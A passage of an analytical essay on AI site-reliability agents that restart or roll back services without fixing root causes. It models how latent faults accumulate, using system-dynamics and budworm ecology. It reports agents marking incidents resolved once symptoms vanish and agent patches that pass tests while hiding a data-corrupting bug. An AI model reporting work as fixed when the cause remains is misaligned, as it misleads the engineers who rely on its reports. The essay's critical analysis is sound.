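# AI agents that fix symptoms and the hidden build-up of system failures

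## Symptoms, causes and what AI operations agents do

Companies that run online services keep engineers on call to deal with faults, such as a payment page that stops loading or a database that refuses connections. Many are site reliability engineers (SREs), whose job is to keep a service within agreed limits of speed and availability. Software vendors now sell AI agents for the same work. An operations agent, also called an AI SRE agent, is a language model connected to a company's monitoring data and sometimes to the controls of the running service. It can investigate a fault and in some cases act on it. According to Great Circle (2026), an incident-management consultancy, the product category barely existed in mid-2024, but by June 2026 every vendor in the field had such an agent.

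Speed is a large part of these agents' appeal. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, advertises its agent as cutting the mean time to resolve an incident from hours to minutes. Some practitioners worry that an agent that is very good at fixing symptoms quickly might leave their causes in place, and might also remove the evidence that would have led someone to those causes. This worry is a hypothesis, and it combines several claims that could each be true or false independently.

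### A payment service that runs out of memory

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on these systems, gives an example that illustrates most of the problem. A company releases a new version of its payment service that keeps objects in a cache, a temporary store in memory, with no size limit, so memory use keeps growing. As memory fills up, the program stalls for garbage collection, the routine that looks for memory it can free, and payment calls slow down. The checkout service gets no answer in time and resends its requests, which adds traffic to a service that is already slow. Waiting times exceed the company's service-level objective, its target for acceptable service, and an alert goes off while customers abandon their orders.

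Whoever answers the alert can restart the service, which clears the program's memory and speeds up payments. But the same release is still running and the cache begins to fill again, so with similar traffic the alert will return after roughly the same interval. Unless someone first saves a memory dump, which is a copy of the program's memory written to disk, the restart also destroys the most direct evidence of the cause. The dump would have shown which objects were piling up in memory and what code was keeping them there. Logs, memory graphs and deployment records survive if the company stores them elsewhere. Repeated restarts add a little evidence, because they give the memory graph a sawtooth shape that an experienced engineer will recognize as a leak. If someone automates the restart so that it happens before the alert threshold is reached, the sawtooth remains but nobody has a reason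 to look at it.

The other option is to roll back to the previous release. Memory use stops growing because the old release doesn't have the unlimited cache. Zhao and colleagues add that recovery is complete only once waiting times are back within target and the queues of delayed requests have drained. Like a restart, a rollback replaces the running program and loses its memory contents, but it leaves much more useful evidence. The company has both releases on file, and the memory graph goes flat when the old one returns, which narrows the search to the lines of code that differ. The flaw is still in the source code, and unless someone corrects it there, a later release can bring it back into production.

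### Faults, symptoms and the trouble with "root cause"

A *fault* is a condition that can cause incorrect behaviour, here the cache without a limit. A *latent fault* is an unrepaired fault, whether or not it is currently causing trouble. A *symptom* is the visible sign of a fault, such as an alert, a crash or a slow page. An *incident* is the period when the service misses its objective or is at credible risk of missing it. Zhao and colleagues also separate an *error*, the wrong state inside the program, from a *failure*, the point at which the service users receive no longer meets its specification. The distinction matters because a system can be in a wrong state for weeks before a customer notices.

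A *mitigation* is an action that restores service, whether or not it removes the root cause. A *root-cause repair* is a change that removes the root cause, so the same fault cannot cause more incidents. The restart is only a mitigation. The rollback is a mitigation that also removes the cause from the running service, and putting a limit on the cache in the source code finishes the repair.

The last term, "root cause", is harder to define. Zhao and colleagues define it as the earliest condition, within the chain of causes under investigation, that an operator could have done something about. Other events may have come before it, and another component may have more abnormal readings. The definition is practical, but the answer depends on how far back the investigators go and whom they count as an operator. In the payment case, the cache is one candidate. Another is the checkout service's unrestrained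 retries, since without them the slowdown might never have breached the target. An investigator who goes back further could name the release process, which let the code through without testing its memory use over time.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, citing Richard Cook's 1998 essay *How Complex Systems Fail*, that several conditions may jointly produce an incident. When an incident has several root causes, a team can repair one and see the incident stop while the others remain. A limit on the cache would end this outage but leave the retry behaviour as a latent fault that another slowdown could trigger. I think mitigation and repair can still be distinguished, but only in a weaker sense, by whether a change removes a given condition or leaves it in place.

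### Why restoring service first is often right

The restart is still a reasonable response. It is quick and easy to understand, and it may be the best thing a tired engineer can do at three in the morning. Customers lose money or patience by the minute, and nobody knows in advance how long a diagnosis will take. In the payment case, delay also makes the problem worse, because every slow call triggers more retries.

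With a few extra minutes, an engineer can preserve evidence of the fault and still restore service. The engineer can save a memory dump before restarting, or take one faulty copy of the service out of the flow of traffic, leave it running for study, and restart the rest. The harm comes when the work stops once service is restored, either because nobody kept the evidence or because nobody feels pressure to use it.

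### What an operations agent reads, decides and may change

An operations agent works in a loop. It starts from an alert or a ticket and reads several kinds of record: metrics (numbers over time, such as memory in use), logs (lines of text that programs write as they run), traces (the path of one request through many services), recent deployments, code, configuration, and runbooks, which are written instructions for known problems. It also draws on a map of which services depend on which. From these it forms candidate causes, picks the next query, reads the result and revises the candidates. Zhao and colleagues write the choice at each step as

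*d*ₜ ~ π(*B*ₜ, *O*₀:ₜ, *G*ₜ, *K*ₜ, *T*, *P*)

where *d*ₜ is the decision at time *t* and π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing. *B*ₜ stands for the agent's current view of the candidate causes, *O*₀:ₜ for everything observed so far, *G*ₜ for the dependency map, *K*ₜ for operational knowledge such as runbooks, *T* for the available tools and *P* for the permissions. The decision may be another query, a test, an action, a handover to a person, or a stop. If it is an action, it must belong to the set that the agent may take without a new human decision.

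The objective for this formula is to restore the operational target while limiting investigation time, tool cost and the risk of the action. It doesn't include removing the cause, so an agent could meet it perfectly and still restart the payment service every night for a year.

Microsoft documents much the same loop for its Azure SRE Agent: diagnose, identify an action, check permissions, carry out or propose the action, then verify that it worked. The agent has read-only access until the customer grants it more. With wider permissions it can restart services, resize machines and change configurations, though Microsoft blocks deletions and any command that touches the store of passwords and keys. A person approves each change in Review mode, while the agent acts without approval in Autonomous mode. The mode is separate from permissions, which determine what the agent can access, and both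 must allow an action before the agent can take it.

Microsoft illustrates the loop with a hypothetical memory problem. At 3:47 in the morning, an alert reports high memory on a service. The agent finds memory at 94% and climbing since 1:30, with no recent deployments, and retrieves a note that a restart resolved a similar incident on 15 January 2026. It proposes a restart, a person approves, memory falls to 42%, and the agent marks the incident resolved. The agent uses the earlier incident as evidence for restarting, but it is equally good evidence that the last restart didn't fix the cause. In this example, "verify" means checking that the symptom has gone. In *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, they often matched a known symptom to a working mitigation without understanding the root cause.

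The same product can leave a better record of the problem. In another Microsoft demonstration, the agent rolls back a slow release, restores service and then files an issue on GitHub, where developers track work on their code. In a third, the agent diagnoses a web application that cannot reach its database and offers a choice of remedies. These include opening the database to public access, which is fast and labelled as a quick restore for systems outside production, and a private connection, which is the slowest and labelled as the long-term solution. The agent has found the cause, but whether the customer gets a lasting repair depends on which option a person picks.

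AWS makes a similar split. Its immediate mitigations include rolling back a code change and raising a limit that traffic has exceeded. A separate function analyses past incidents and recommends longer-term changes, such as adding an index to a database table so that the service doesn't scan the whole table for each request. The AWS agent only recently gained the ability to create or modify resources, which the product's change log, *What's new*, lists under 25 August 2026. These actions stay off until the customer enables them.

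AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) permits the agent to perform nearly every operation except those on identity, accounts and credentials. In practice its actions are much more limited, as Takayama (2026) found in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* after deliberately breaking a demonstration network. The agent first planned to restore a deleted firewall rule, but AWS's controls blocked it because that operation was not on the list of supported actions. In a second scenario, the agent proposed restoring a missing network route, and the application recovered after Takayama approved the plan. According to AWS's documentation, the agent will also refuse to delete resources, even if an operator approves.

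Vendors are pushing to give agents more authority. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reported on 2 December 2026 that NeuBird AI had launched a product that makes its agent the incident commander, the role that directs everyone else during an outage, and brings people in when their judgment is needed. This description comes from the vendor, in an interview at a trade event. *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026) is more reserved. Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at the AI company Anthropic, rates language models as superhuman at reading logs and traces but finds that they still struggle to tell causation from correlation, which root-cause repair depends on.

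### What researchers have tested

Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models, using literature available up to August 2026. They classified each system by the strongest behaviour its evaluators had tested, ignoring what its designers intended it to do in future.

| Authority level | What the system does without a new human decision | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Scores or ranks data that people supply | 0 |
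| L1, copilot | Retrieves, explains and recommends | 14 |
| L2, read-only investigator | Chooses its own queries, changes nothing | 6 |
| L3, supervised operator | Prepares or executes a bounded action that a person has approved | 0 |
| L4, bounded closed loop | Investigates and executes reversible actions approved in advance | 2 |

They also graded the evidence behind each system from E0 to E4. E0 is an untested concept. E1 is a benchmark, including tests in which researchers inject faults. E2 is an offline replay of past production incidents. E3 is a user study or a real deployment, which shows that people use the system but not that outcomes improved. E4 is a controlled comparison in production that measures both recovery and adverse effects.

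Neither of the two systems that can change a service has E4 evidence. The evidence for Nissist, which executes steps from troubleshooting guides, is a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. The evidence for STRATUS, which can undo its own changes, is benchmark results. Zhao and colleagues found only one E4 result in the wider literature, for an older system called Narya, whose evaluators followed production outcomes for fifteen months. Narya predicts virtual machine failures and chooses from a small set of preventive actions, without using a language model.

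The audit covers published research and excludes claims made only in marketing, so the Microsoft and AWS products are not among the 22. Both companies sell an arrangement in which a person approves each change (L3), and the audit found nothing at that level.

A more important gap for the present question is that none of the 22 systems has been evaluated on learning from incidents, the last stage of handling them. One of the usual measures of learning is the recurrence rate, how often the same incident comes back, which would distinguish a repair from a restart. Even E4 evidence might not settle the question, because a short trial could show faster recovery but end before the neglected faults did any harm.

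### Four claims inside one worry

*The Agentic Debugger's Trap*, published on tianpan.co in May 2026 by Tian Pan, who writes about software engineering, describes a bug that a colleague of Pan's caught after three engineers had "fixed" it in the previous six weeks. Each engineer had accepted a patch from an AI agent, each in a different file. Every patch passed its tests and made the reported error disappear, but the cause remained. It was an off-by-one mistake in a pagination cursor, the marker that records where one page of results ends and the next begins. By the time the bug surfaced again, it had been corrupting data for forty days.

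Pan argues that a working patch used to be decent evidence that somebody understood the bug, because finding out why a program failed took hours and writing the patch took minutes. Agents have made patches quick to write, but understanding the bug takes as long as before. This explanation is plausible, but the cursor case is one anecdote, and engineers were patching symptoms long before they had AI. Pan also cites an industry survey in which 43% of AI-generated code changes needed more debugging in production, and a 2025 randomized trial by the evaluator METR in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools than without. Those figures concern the quality of AI-written code and the speed of the people using AI tools, but as Pan reports them, they don't compare how often agents and people leave a root cause in place. Pan also goes too far in arguing that agents are bound to be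 bad at spotting a pattern across incidents. AWS sells a function for that, though its feature list doesn't include any measure of how well the function works.

The first claim, *accumulation*, is that the number of latent faults grows when mitigation replaces root-cause repair. If the agent restarts the service at night and an engineer corrects the code the next day, nothing accumulates. If the team would never have repaired the fault anyway, the agent hasn't made anything worse.

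*Signal loss* occurs when mitigation removes evidence that would have led someone to the root cause. The wiped memory in the payment case is one example. Pan describes another, in which a faulty database query produces duplicate rows and agents remove the duplicates separately from a dashboard, an export file and an email digest. Each incident report then records only a local fix, so someone who searches the reports later will not find the query that caused all three problems.

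*Skill loss* is the decline in people's ability to find and repair root causes when they stop practising. Great Circle argues that routine operations work taught engineers how their systems behave, and that they relied on this knowledge in emergencies without noticing where it came from. Its example is an auto-scaler, a tool that adds servers as traffic rises. The tool works so well that engineers stop thinking about scaling. Then one day it starts so many servers at once that they overwhelm the database, time out and try again. The engineers who respond have to reason about scaling after years of not thinking about it.

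*Suppression bias*, a term from wildfire research, is the effect where stopping all the mild events leaves only the severe ones. Suppose a service has 100 incidents a year, 90 mild and 10 severe, and an agent stops every mild one. The share of incidents that are severe rises from 10% to 100%, although the service is no more fragile than before.

Any of the four can hold without the other three. An agent that restarts a service and files a full memory dump each time preserves the evidence, but faults still accumulate if nobody reads the dumps. Evidence can also be lost without faults accumulating, if a team replaces its software so often that old faults disappear with the old code. An agent that repaired the root cause perfectly every time would leave fewer latent faults than people do, but those people could still get out of practice. And if a company sees only disasters after it installs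 an agent, it cannot tell from that alone whether its systems have decayed, its engineers have lost skill, or the agent has dealt with everything else.

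## Feedback models of quick fixes and neglected repairs

The claim that latent faults accumulate needs an explanation of why a quick fix would keep people from repairing the cause later. Two come from system dynamics, a field that models organizations as quantities that build up, drain away and influence one another in loops. In *shifting the burden*, a quick fix relieves a problem and so weakens the effort to solve it at its source. In the *capability trap*, urgent work uses up the time for maintenance. Management researchers described both patterns long before AI agents existed, and the two have partly opposite implications for an operations agent.

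### Shifting the burden

Shifting the burden is one of the "archetypes", or recurring feedback patterns, that MIT researcher Peter Senge set out in *The Fifth Discipline*. The book brought them to a broad management audience, according to The Systems Thinker's *Systems Archetypes Basics* (2016). Kim draws the pattern with three loops in *Systems Archetypes at a Glance*.

Two of the three loops are balancing loops, in which a change triggers a response that counteracts it, as a thermostat does. Both start from the same symptom, such as the memory alert in the payment service. In the fast loop, the alert leads to a restart, and the memory reading returns to a healthy level within minutes. In the slow loop, the alert leads to an investigation and then to a limit on the cache, which ends the alerts only after a delay. The third loop is reinforcing, meaning that it amplifies a change already under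 way. Repeated use of the quick fix has a side effect that makes the lasting solution harder, which in the payment case could be signal loss or skill loss.

Even without a side effect, the two balancing loops compete, because the restart removes the alert that made the investigation urgent. In The Systems Thinker's *Shifting the Burden*, Daniel Kim describes a refrigerator manufacturer that is short of engineers. It hires an outside firm to design a new product and also starts recruiting its own engineers. The outside firm does good work, the shortage becomes less pressing, and recruitment stalls until the next shortage, when the company does the same again. Kim argues more generally that people put more effort into a solution when the symptom is acute and less when it is under control.

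Some years before the book, Senge (1985), in *Systems Principles for Leadership*, simulated a growing company whose sales outrun its capacity to deliver. Deliveries slow down, customers notice, and demand starts to fall at around month 40. A sales promotion at month 46 lifts demand by 15% over three months, but nine months after the promotion began, demand is back at its depressed level. The promotion does not add capacity, so the extra orders only delay deliveries further.

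In a second version the company can add capacity when deliveries run late. Late deliveries should prompt that investment, but they last for only about a year. Customers go elsewhere, the remaining orders fit the existing capacity, and delivery times return to target. As Senge puts it, "the evidence that capacity is inadequate has disappeared". This is close to signal loss, although nobody has deleted a record. The company's delivery target also drifts from 2 months to 2.6, which makes the shortfall look smaller than it is. When Senge held the target fixed and changed nothing else, demand after ten years was eight times higher. That figure depends on the simulation's assumptions, including an unlimited market, but it shows how much a small change in the accepted standard can matter.

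In *Thinking in Systems* (2008), the systems scientist Donella Meadows describes a variant that fits an operations agent even better, which she calls "shifting the burden to the intervenor". A capable outsider steps in to help a system that maintains itself, but not very well. The outsider quickly gets the system into the state everyone wants. The problem then returns because nobody has dealt with its cause, and the outsider applies more of the same remedy. This becomes a trap if the help weakens the system's ability to maintain itself, whether through damage or neglect. The system then needs more help to get the same result, which weakens that ability further.

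Meadows accepts some of these handovers. Smallpox vaccination replaced partial natural immunity with full protection, which Meadows considers plainly better if the protection lasts. Kim likewise thinks outsourcing payroll may be prudent for a company that doesn't need to be good at it. In a keynote that The Systems Thinker published as *Creating the World Anew*, Senge endorses a listener's warning against assuming that symptomatic solutions are bad, with the example of a physician who does whatever it takes to keep a dying patient alive. The archetype therefore doesn't imply that the restart at three in the morning is a mistake.

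One weakness of the model is that it depends on a clear line between symptomatic and fundamental solutions. The Systems Thinker's *Shifting the Burden Revisited* concedes that each search for a cause uncovers new layers of problems. The term "root cause" has the same difficulty.

A larger limitation is that the archetype shows the direction of each influence but not its strength. Its supporters mostly illustrate it with cases whose outcome was already known, and almost any recurring problem can be drawn as two balancing loops and a side effect. Determining whether a particular agent leaves a company worse off requires knowing how often the company would have repaired the cause without the agent.

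### The capability trap

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*, trace the problem to how people divide their time. In their model, which grew out of field research in manufacturing and product development, output equals hours worked times capability, the output from each hour. Working 20% longer can raise output by 20%, but only while the overtime continues. Time spent improving the process raises the output of every later hour. Capability also decays without maintenance, because machines wear and procedures go out of date.

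Suppose output falls short of its target and managers press people to produce more. Once people have given up their breaks and evenings, the remaining hours have to come out of maintenance and improvement. Output rises immediately, while capability hardly changes at first. Repenning and Sterman call this the "grace period", when a factory saves the cost of maintenance and also gains the hours its machines would have been off. Then capability declines and output falls short again, trapping the factory in a cycle where the pressure returns with less capability to meet it. In simulations from the same starting point, working harder improved performance at first but later worsened it, while spending more time on improvement had the opposite effect.

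A year later, Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, gave the model a structure that applies almost directly to software operations. Its two stocks, or accumulated quantities, are defects (such as faulty parts) and *process problems*, the root causes of defects (such as a dull cutting tool). A process problem creates defects for as long as it exists, so people can correct defects forever without reducing the number of problems. In an online service, the process problems are latent faults and the defects are incidents.

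This structure also explains why warning signs appear late. Suppose a team removes ten process problems a week while six new ones appear, so the stock shrinks by four. If the team cuts its repair work to seven a week, the stock still shrinks, and the cut looks harmless. If it cuts again to five, the stock begins to grow, but defects rise only gradually, weeks or months after the decision that caused them. By then other things will have changed, so it is hard to identify the cause.

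Repenning and Sterman give four reasons why people prefer to correct defects even when they know that prevention is worthwhile. Defects are visible and literally get in the way, while process problems are hidden inside machines or in the relations between parts of a process. Correction also works faster than prevention, and it is more certain to work. Finally, defective goods represent money already spent, which managers want to recover. The first three reasons apply at least as strongly to a crashed service as to a pile of faulty parts. Laboratory work they cite suggests that experience alone doesn't change this preference. In simulations of supply chains, fisheries and forest fires, participants gave far too much weight to immediate benefits, and some let their own firefighting headquarters burn down.

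Managers can also misread the results. In an example from the 2001 paper, a team has to find six more hours of productive work per person each week. People find two hours by cutting breaks and web browsing, and take the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees a gain of six hours and concludes that pressure works, overestimating its effect by a factor of three. A company that installs an operations agent and sees incidents drop could make a similar mistake if some of the drop comes from people no longer making repairs that they will need later.

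But the capability trap is also a good argument for operations agents. Companies fall into the trap because urgent work takes time away from repair, and an agent that does the urgent work frees that time. An engineer who isn't restarting services at night can spend the day finding out why they needed restarting. The "shifting the burden" model suggests the opposite effect, because an engineer who gets no alerts has time for the repair but no reason to begin it. Which effect is stronger depends on how the company uses the freed time. If managers reserve it for repair, the reinforcing loop can work in the company's favour, with fewer faults leaving more time to remove faults. If managers cut the team instead, the company loses both the time for repairs and the pressure to make them. Repenning and Sterman found that companies often chose cuts.

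### A small model of latent faults

The following illustrative model was made for this text. It uses round numbers for easy arithmetic and isn't based on any company's data. It includes the main effect of shifting the burden, in which people repair causes because they see symptoms, but leaves out the side effects and the limits on people's time.

Let *L* be the number of latent faults in a company's services. New faults arrive at a rate of *a* per week, and each one causes *q* incidents a week until somebody repairs it. An agent silences a share *s* of the incidents, by restarting something before anyone notices, for example. People see the rest, which is *q*(1 − *s*)*L* incidents a week, and they repair the root cause after a share *p* of those. The number of faults then changes at the rate

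*dL*/*dt* = *a* − *pq*(1 − *s*)*L*

It stops changing when repairs match arrivals, which happens at *L* = *a*/(*pq*(1 − *s*)).

In one example, two new faults arrive each week (*a* = 2), each fault causes an incident every two weeks (*q* = 0.5), and people make a repair after one in five visible incidents (*p* = 0.2). Without an agent, *L* settles at 20 faults. These cause ten incidents a week, and people respond with two repairs, which matches the rate of new faults. The company then installs an agent that silences 90% of incidents (*s* = 0.9) and never repairs a cause. At first, people see one incident a week instead of ten, so they make one repair every five weeks, while two new faults still arrive every week. *L* grows until it settles at 200.

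| Weeks after adoption | Latent faults | Incidents people see per week | Incidents the agent silences per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 20 | 1 | 9 |
| 26 | 61 | 3.1 | 28 |
| 52 | 93 | 4.7 | 42 |
| 100 | 134 | 6.7 | 60 |
| 200 | 176 | 8.8 | 79 |
| Eventually | 200 | 10 | 90 |

The growth has a time constant of 100 weeks, so about 63% of the gap closes in that time. A company that evaluated the agent after three months would find visible incidents down by almost 80%, and after a year they would still be down by more than half. Senge's remark that a long delay makes people more likely to repeat an ineffective remedy applies here, since a company would have little reason to remove an agent with those results. The agent's workload, a form of control effort shown in the last column, gives a much earlier warning because it triples in the first six months.

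Visible incidents return to ten a week however good the agent is at silencing them, as long as it doesn't silence them all. People have to make two repairs a week to keep *L* steady, and they make one repair for every five incidents they see, so they need to see ten. A better agent only raises the number of faults needed to produce those ten visible incidents. The same kind of compensation made Senge's sales promotion fail.

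As *L* climbs from 20 to 200, people see 900 fewer incidents than they would without the agent. They make one repair for every five incidents they see, so they make 180 fewer repairs, which equals the growth in *L*.

If the company then switches the agent off, or it stops working, visible incidents jump to 100 a week. Meadows compares the end of such a dependence to withdrawal, when people have to face the real condition of the system. If people keep repairing one cause for every five incidents, *L* falls back with a time constant of ten weeks, and the surplus incidents total 900. In that case the agent has only postponed them. But the team would have to make 20 repairs a week at first, when it is used to making two. If it can manage no more than four, *L* takes 80 weeks to fall from 200 to 40, and the surplus incidents total about 4,100. The limit on repair time, which is the central idea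 of the capability trap, therefore greatly increases the number of incidents that follow the loss of the agent.

If the agent is never switched off, people never see more incidents than they did at the start. Any harm then has to come from the extra faults combining, as the unlimited cache and the checkout service's retries did in the payment case. Twenty faults can form 190 pairs, and 200 faults can form 19,900. Most pairs are harmless because the two faults sit in parts of the system that never interact. But if one pair in 10,000 could cause a serious outage, the expected number of such pairs would rise from about 0.02 to about 2. The one in 10,000 is another invented figure, and the equation for *L* doesn't include this effect. Much of the worry about hidden fragility depends on how often latent faults combine, which is an empirical question.

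### When the agent also repairs causes

An agent that never repairs a cause is the worst case. Let the agent's work lead to a root-cause repair in a share *g* of the incidents it silences. It doesn't matter who makes the repair. If the agent files an issue after a rollback, as in Microsoft's demonstration, and a developer corrects the code because of it, that counts towards *g*. If the issue sits unread, it doesn't. The number of faults now settles at

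*L* = *a*/(*q*[*p*(1 − *s*) + *gs*])

The expression in square brackets is the share of all incidents that lead to a repair. Without an agent, that share is *p*. The agent therefore increases the number of latent faults only if *p*(1 − *s*) + *gs* is less than *p*, which simplifies to *g* < *p*. The number of incidents the agent silences affects how much harm it does, but not whether it does any.

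| Share of silenced incidents that lead to a repair (*g*) | Latent faults in the long run | Incidents people see per week | Time constant in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 62 | 3.1 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 36 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 0.2 (equal to *p*) | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

An agent with *g* = 0.4 leaves about half as many latent faults as before and one-twentieth as many visible incidents. Small values of *g* also help a lot. One repair for every twenty silenced incidents prevents more than three-quarters of the 180 extra faults.

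The comparison with *p* is a problem for critics of agents, because *p* may be low. Tired or pressured engineers restart services and move on, and the capability trap gives reasons to expect this in a busy team. An agent with a mediocre record of repairing causes could still do better. The comparison is also a problem for vendors, because with *g* = 0.1, people see 82% fewer incidents than before, permanently, while the services contain 80% more latent faults. A company that counts only visible incidents would call that a success and have no way to discover the latent faults. Recovery time does not measure *g* either.

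### How much depends on the assumptions

The model assumes that faults arrive at a constant rate. But Repenning and Sterman attribute process problems to wear and to changes in products and procedures, and software changes constantly. If a company uses the time an agent saves to release twice as much new code with the same density of faults, both *a* and *L* double.

Quick fixes can also introduce faults, such as a raised limit that nobody lowers again or a patch that hides an error. Suppose a share *b* of the agent's quick fixes each add a fault, and *g* is zero again. Faults then arrive faster as *L* grows. If one fix in 100 adds a fault, *L* settles at about 364 instead of 200. If more than about one in 45 does, repairs never catch up and *L* grows without limit. A team without an agent can add faults far more often before this happens. If people see every incident and repair one cause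 in five, the threshold is almost one new fault for every five incidents.

Treating all faults as equal is a stronger assumption, because faults differ, for example, in how often they cause trouble. Suppose that half of new faults cause an incident every week and the other half cause one every ten weeks. An agent that silences 90% of incidents and repairs nothing eventually multiplies both kinds by ten. But the less frequent kind builds up over a decade or more, so after one year the total is only 2.3 times its old level, compared with 4.7 times in the basic model. The slower build-up gives a company more time to notice and makes a short trial less informative.

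Differences in what the agent can repair matter much more. The value *g* = 0.4 could mean that the agent has a 40% chance of removing any given cause each time it acts. Every fault would then be removed eventually, because a fault that survives one incident has the same chance of being removed at the next. It could also mean that the agent always repairs 40% of the kinds of fault that arrive and never repairs the other 60%. In that case *L* settles at about 122, not 10.5. The faults it can't repair keep causing incidents, until fewer than 2% of the incidents it silences lead to a repair. The agent would score 40% in both cases on a test that presents each kind of fault once. There are also faults that people can't diagnose, and those that nobody can diagnose accumulate with or without an agent, so a fair comparison has to account for whether the agent fails on the same faults as the people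 who have stopped looking.

Faults also differ in how much damage they do, which a count of latent faults does not measure. If a service leaks memory slowly and a nightly restart causes no problems, leaving the leak alone for years may be the right decision. An agent that silenced only incidents of this kind could raise *L* tenfold while doing very little harm.

The most doubtful assumption is that people repair causes only after incidents they have seen. This takes Kim's point about effort and symptoms to an extreme. Real companies also find faults through code review, testing and planned maintenance, and other faults vanish when a team retires the code that contains them. Suppose each fault has a 2% chance per week of disappearing in one of these ways. The agent that repairs nothing then raises *L* from about 17 to 67, a fourfold increase instead of a tenfold one. If the chance is 10%,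 *L* rises only from 10 to 18. A company with strong habits of preventive work is therefore at much less risk from an agent that only treats symptoms, as long as it keeps those habits once the incidents stop.

The model also holds *p* fixed, although people with fewer incidents to handle could investigate each one more thoroughly. In the example, even if people repaired the cause of every incident they saw, *L* would settle at 40, twice its level without the agent, because they would see too few incidents to find all the faults. More thorough investigation can make up for the missing incidents only if the agent silences no more than 80% of all incidents. If it silences more, people also have to look for faults whose incidents they haven't seen, and the agent's log of restarts is an obvious place to start.

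## Ecological models of systems made fragile by steady control

In the model of latent faults above, incidents rise in proportion to the number of faults, with no sudden collapse. Some natural systems do change suddenly. A lake can stay clear while phosphorus from sewage collects in its sediment, then switch to murky water full of algae, and recovery can be difficult or impossible. In several ecological models of such switches, a manager who keeps the system steady from year to year brings the switch closer. If online services have similar switches, an operations agent could do more damage than a count of latent faults suggests.

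### Quick recovery and room for disturbance

The ecologist C. S. Holling (1973) distinguished stability from resilience in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*. *Stability* is a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. *Resilience* is the amount of disturbance a system can absorb and still persist with the same relationships between its parts. Software engineers often use "resilience" to mean quick recovery, which Holling called stability.

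Holling pictured the forces on a system as a bowl with a slice cut out of one side. A ball inside rolls back to the bottom after a push, unless the push carries it over the lowest point of the rim. The slope determines stability. Resilience depends on the bowl's width and the height of the rim's lowest point. Someone who watches only small movements near the bottom can make the ball settle faster without noticing that the rim is wearing down.

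Holling's example of the danger is a fishery managed for the largest steady catch. The fishing that keeps the catch steady may also reduce the population's ability to recover, so that a rare event it would once have survived now causes a collapse. Holling also cites an analysis of thirty years of records of Canadian forest insects. Populations in harsh climates fluctuated widely but withstood extremes better than the steadier populations in mild climates. This is weak evidence about control, because the insects had evolved in those climates and nobody had been keeping their numbers steady.

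### The budworm and the forest

The spruce budworm is an insect whose larvae eat the needles of balsam fir and spruce in eastern North America. *A Case Study of Forest Ecosystem/Pest Management* (Holling, Dantzig and colleagues, 1975) describes four outbreaks recorded in tree rings since 1770, each lasting 7 to 16 years, with 34 to 72 years between them. Between outbreaks the insect is so rare that observers can barely detect it.

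Ludwig, Jones and Holling (1978), in *Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems*, explained this pattern with one equation for the insects and a slower process for the trees. With the letters changed slightly, the equation for the insects is

*dN*/*dt* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*) − *BN*²/(*A*² + *N*²)

Here *N* is the number of budworm per acre. The first term is growth at rate *r*, which slows as the insects approach *K*, the number the foliage can feed. The second term is the number birds eat. Birds mostly ignore budworm when it is rare, because they have other food. As it becomes more common they learn to search for it, but each bird can eat only so much, and territorial behaviour limits how many birds there are. *B* is the most the birds can eat in a year, and *A* is the budworm density at which they eat half of that.

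Measuring the population in units of *A*, so that *u* = *N*/*A*, leaves only two quantities that matter: *R* = *rA*/*B* and *Q* = *K*/*A*. The population stops changing, other than at zero, when

*R*(1 − *u*/*Q*) = *u*/(1 + *u*²)

The left side is growth per insect, a straight line that slopes down from *R*. The right side is each insect's risk of being eaten, a hump that peaks at ½ when *u* = 1. The line can cross the hump three times. The lowest crossing is a stable population that the birds hold down, and the highest is an outbreak that only the food supply limits. The middle crossing is unstable. Below it, the birds push the population back down, and above it the insects multiply faster than the birds can eat them.

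The slow process is the growth of foliage. More branches feed more insects, so *K* rises in proportion to foliage. *A* also rises in proportion to foliage, because birds search branches, and the same number of insects is harder to find when spread over more branches. *Q* therefore stays constant while *R* grows with the forest. Once *R* passes about ½, the line rises above the top of the hump and the low equilibrium disappears.

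The table shows this equation applied to values that Ludwig and colleagues drew from field data and a detailed simulation. These values give *Q* = 302 and *R* = 0.994 for a mature forest.

| Foliage, as a share of a mature forest's | Low stable population (larvae per branch) | Population that escapes the birds | Outbreak population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.23 | 5.4 | 330 |
| 40% | 0.55 | 2.3 | 332 |
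| 50% | 0.97 | 1.3 | 333 |
| 60% | none | none | 333 |

As foliage grows from 20% to 50% of its mature level, the ordinary population stays below one larva per branch, which is negligible beside an outbreak. But to escape control by birds, the population would have to multiply 24-fold in the younger forest and only 1.3-fold in the older one. A run of warm, dry summers, which helps larvae survive, can then start an outbreak while the low equilibrium still exists. An observer who counted only insects would see very little change until it was almost too late. Even after the birds have lost control, their feeding slows the population's growth so much that the outbreak takes years to become obvious.

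Once an outbreak starts, foliage would have to fall far below the trigger point, to about 1.3% of its mature level with *Q* fixed, before the birds regained control. Weakened trees also produce less foliage, and the reduced food supply can end an outbreak sooner, but usually after much of the forest has died. The exact trigger point is uncertain because Ludwig and colleagues also give *R* = 1.72 for a mature forest, which doesn't follow from their listed values and would put the trigger at 29% of mature foliage instead of about half.

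### What spraying did in New Brunswick

The Canadian province of New Brunswick, whose economy depended heavily on forestry, began a large insecticide programme in 1951. Holling and colleagues acknowledge that the programme kept tree deaths low, but add that it did so "at the price of maintaining incipient outbreak conditions" over a considerably larger area than in the past.

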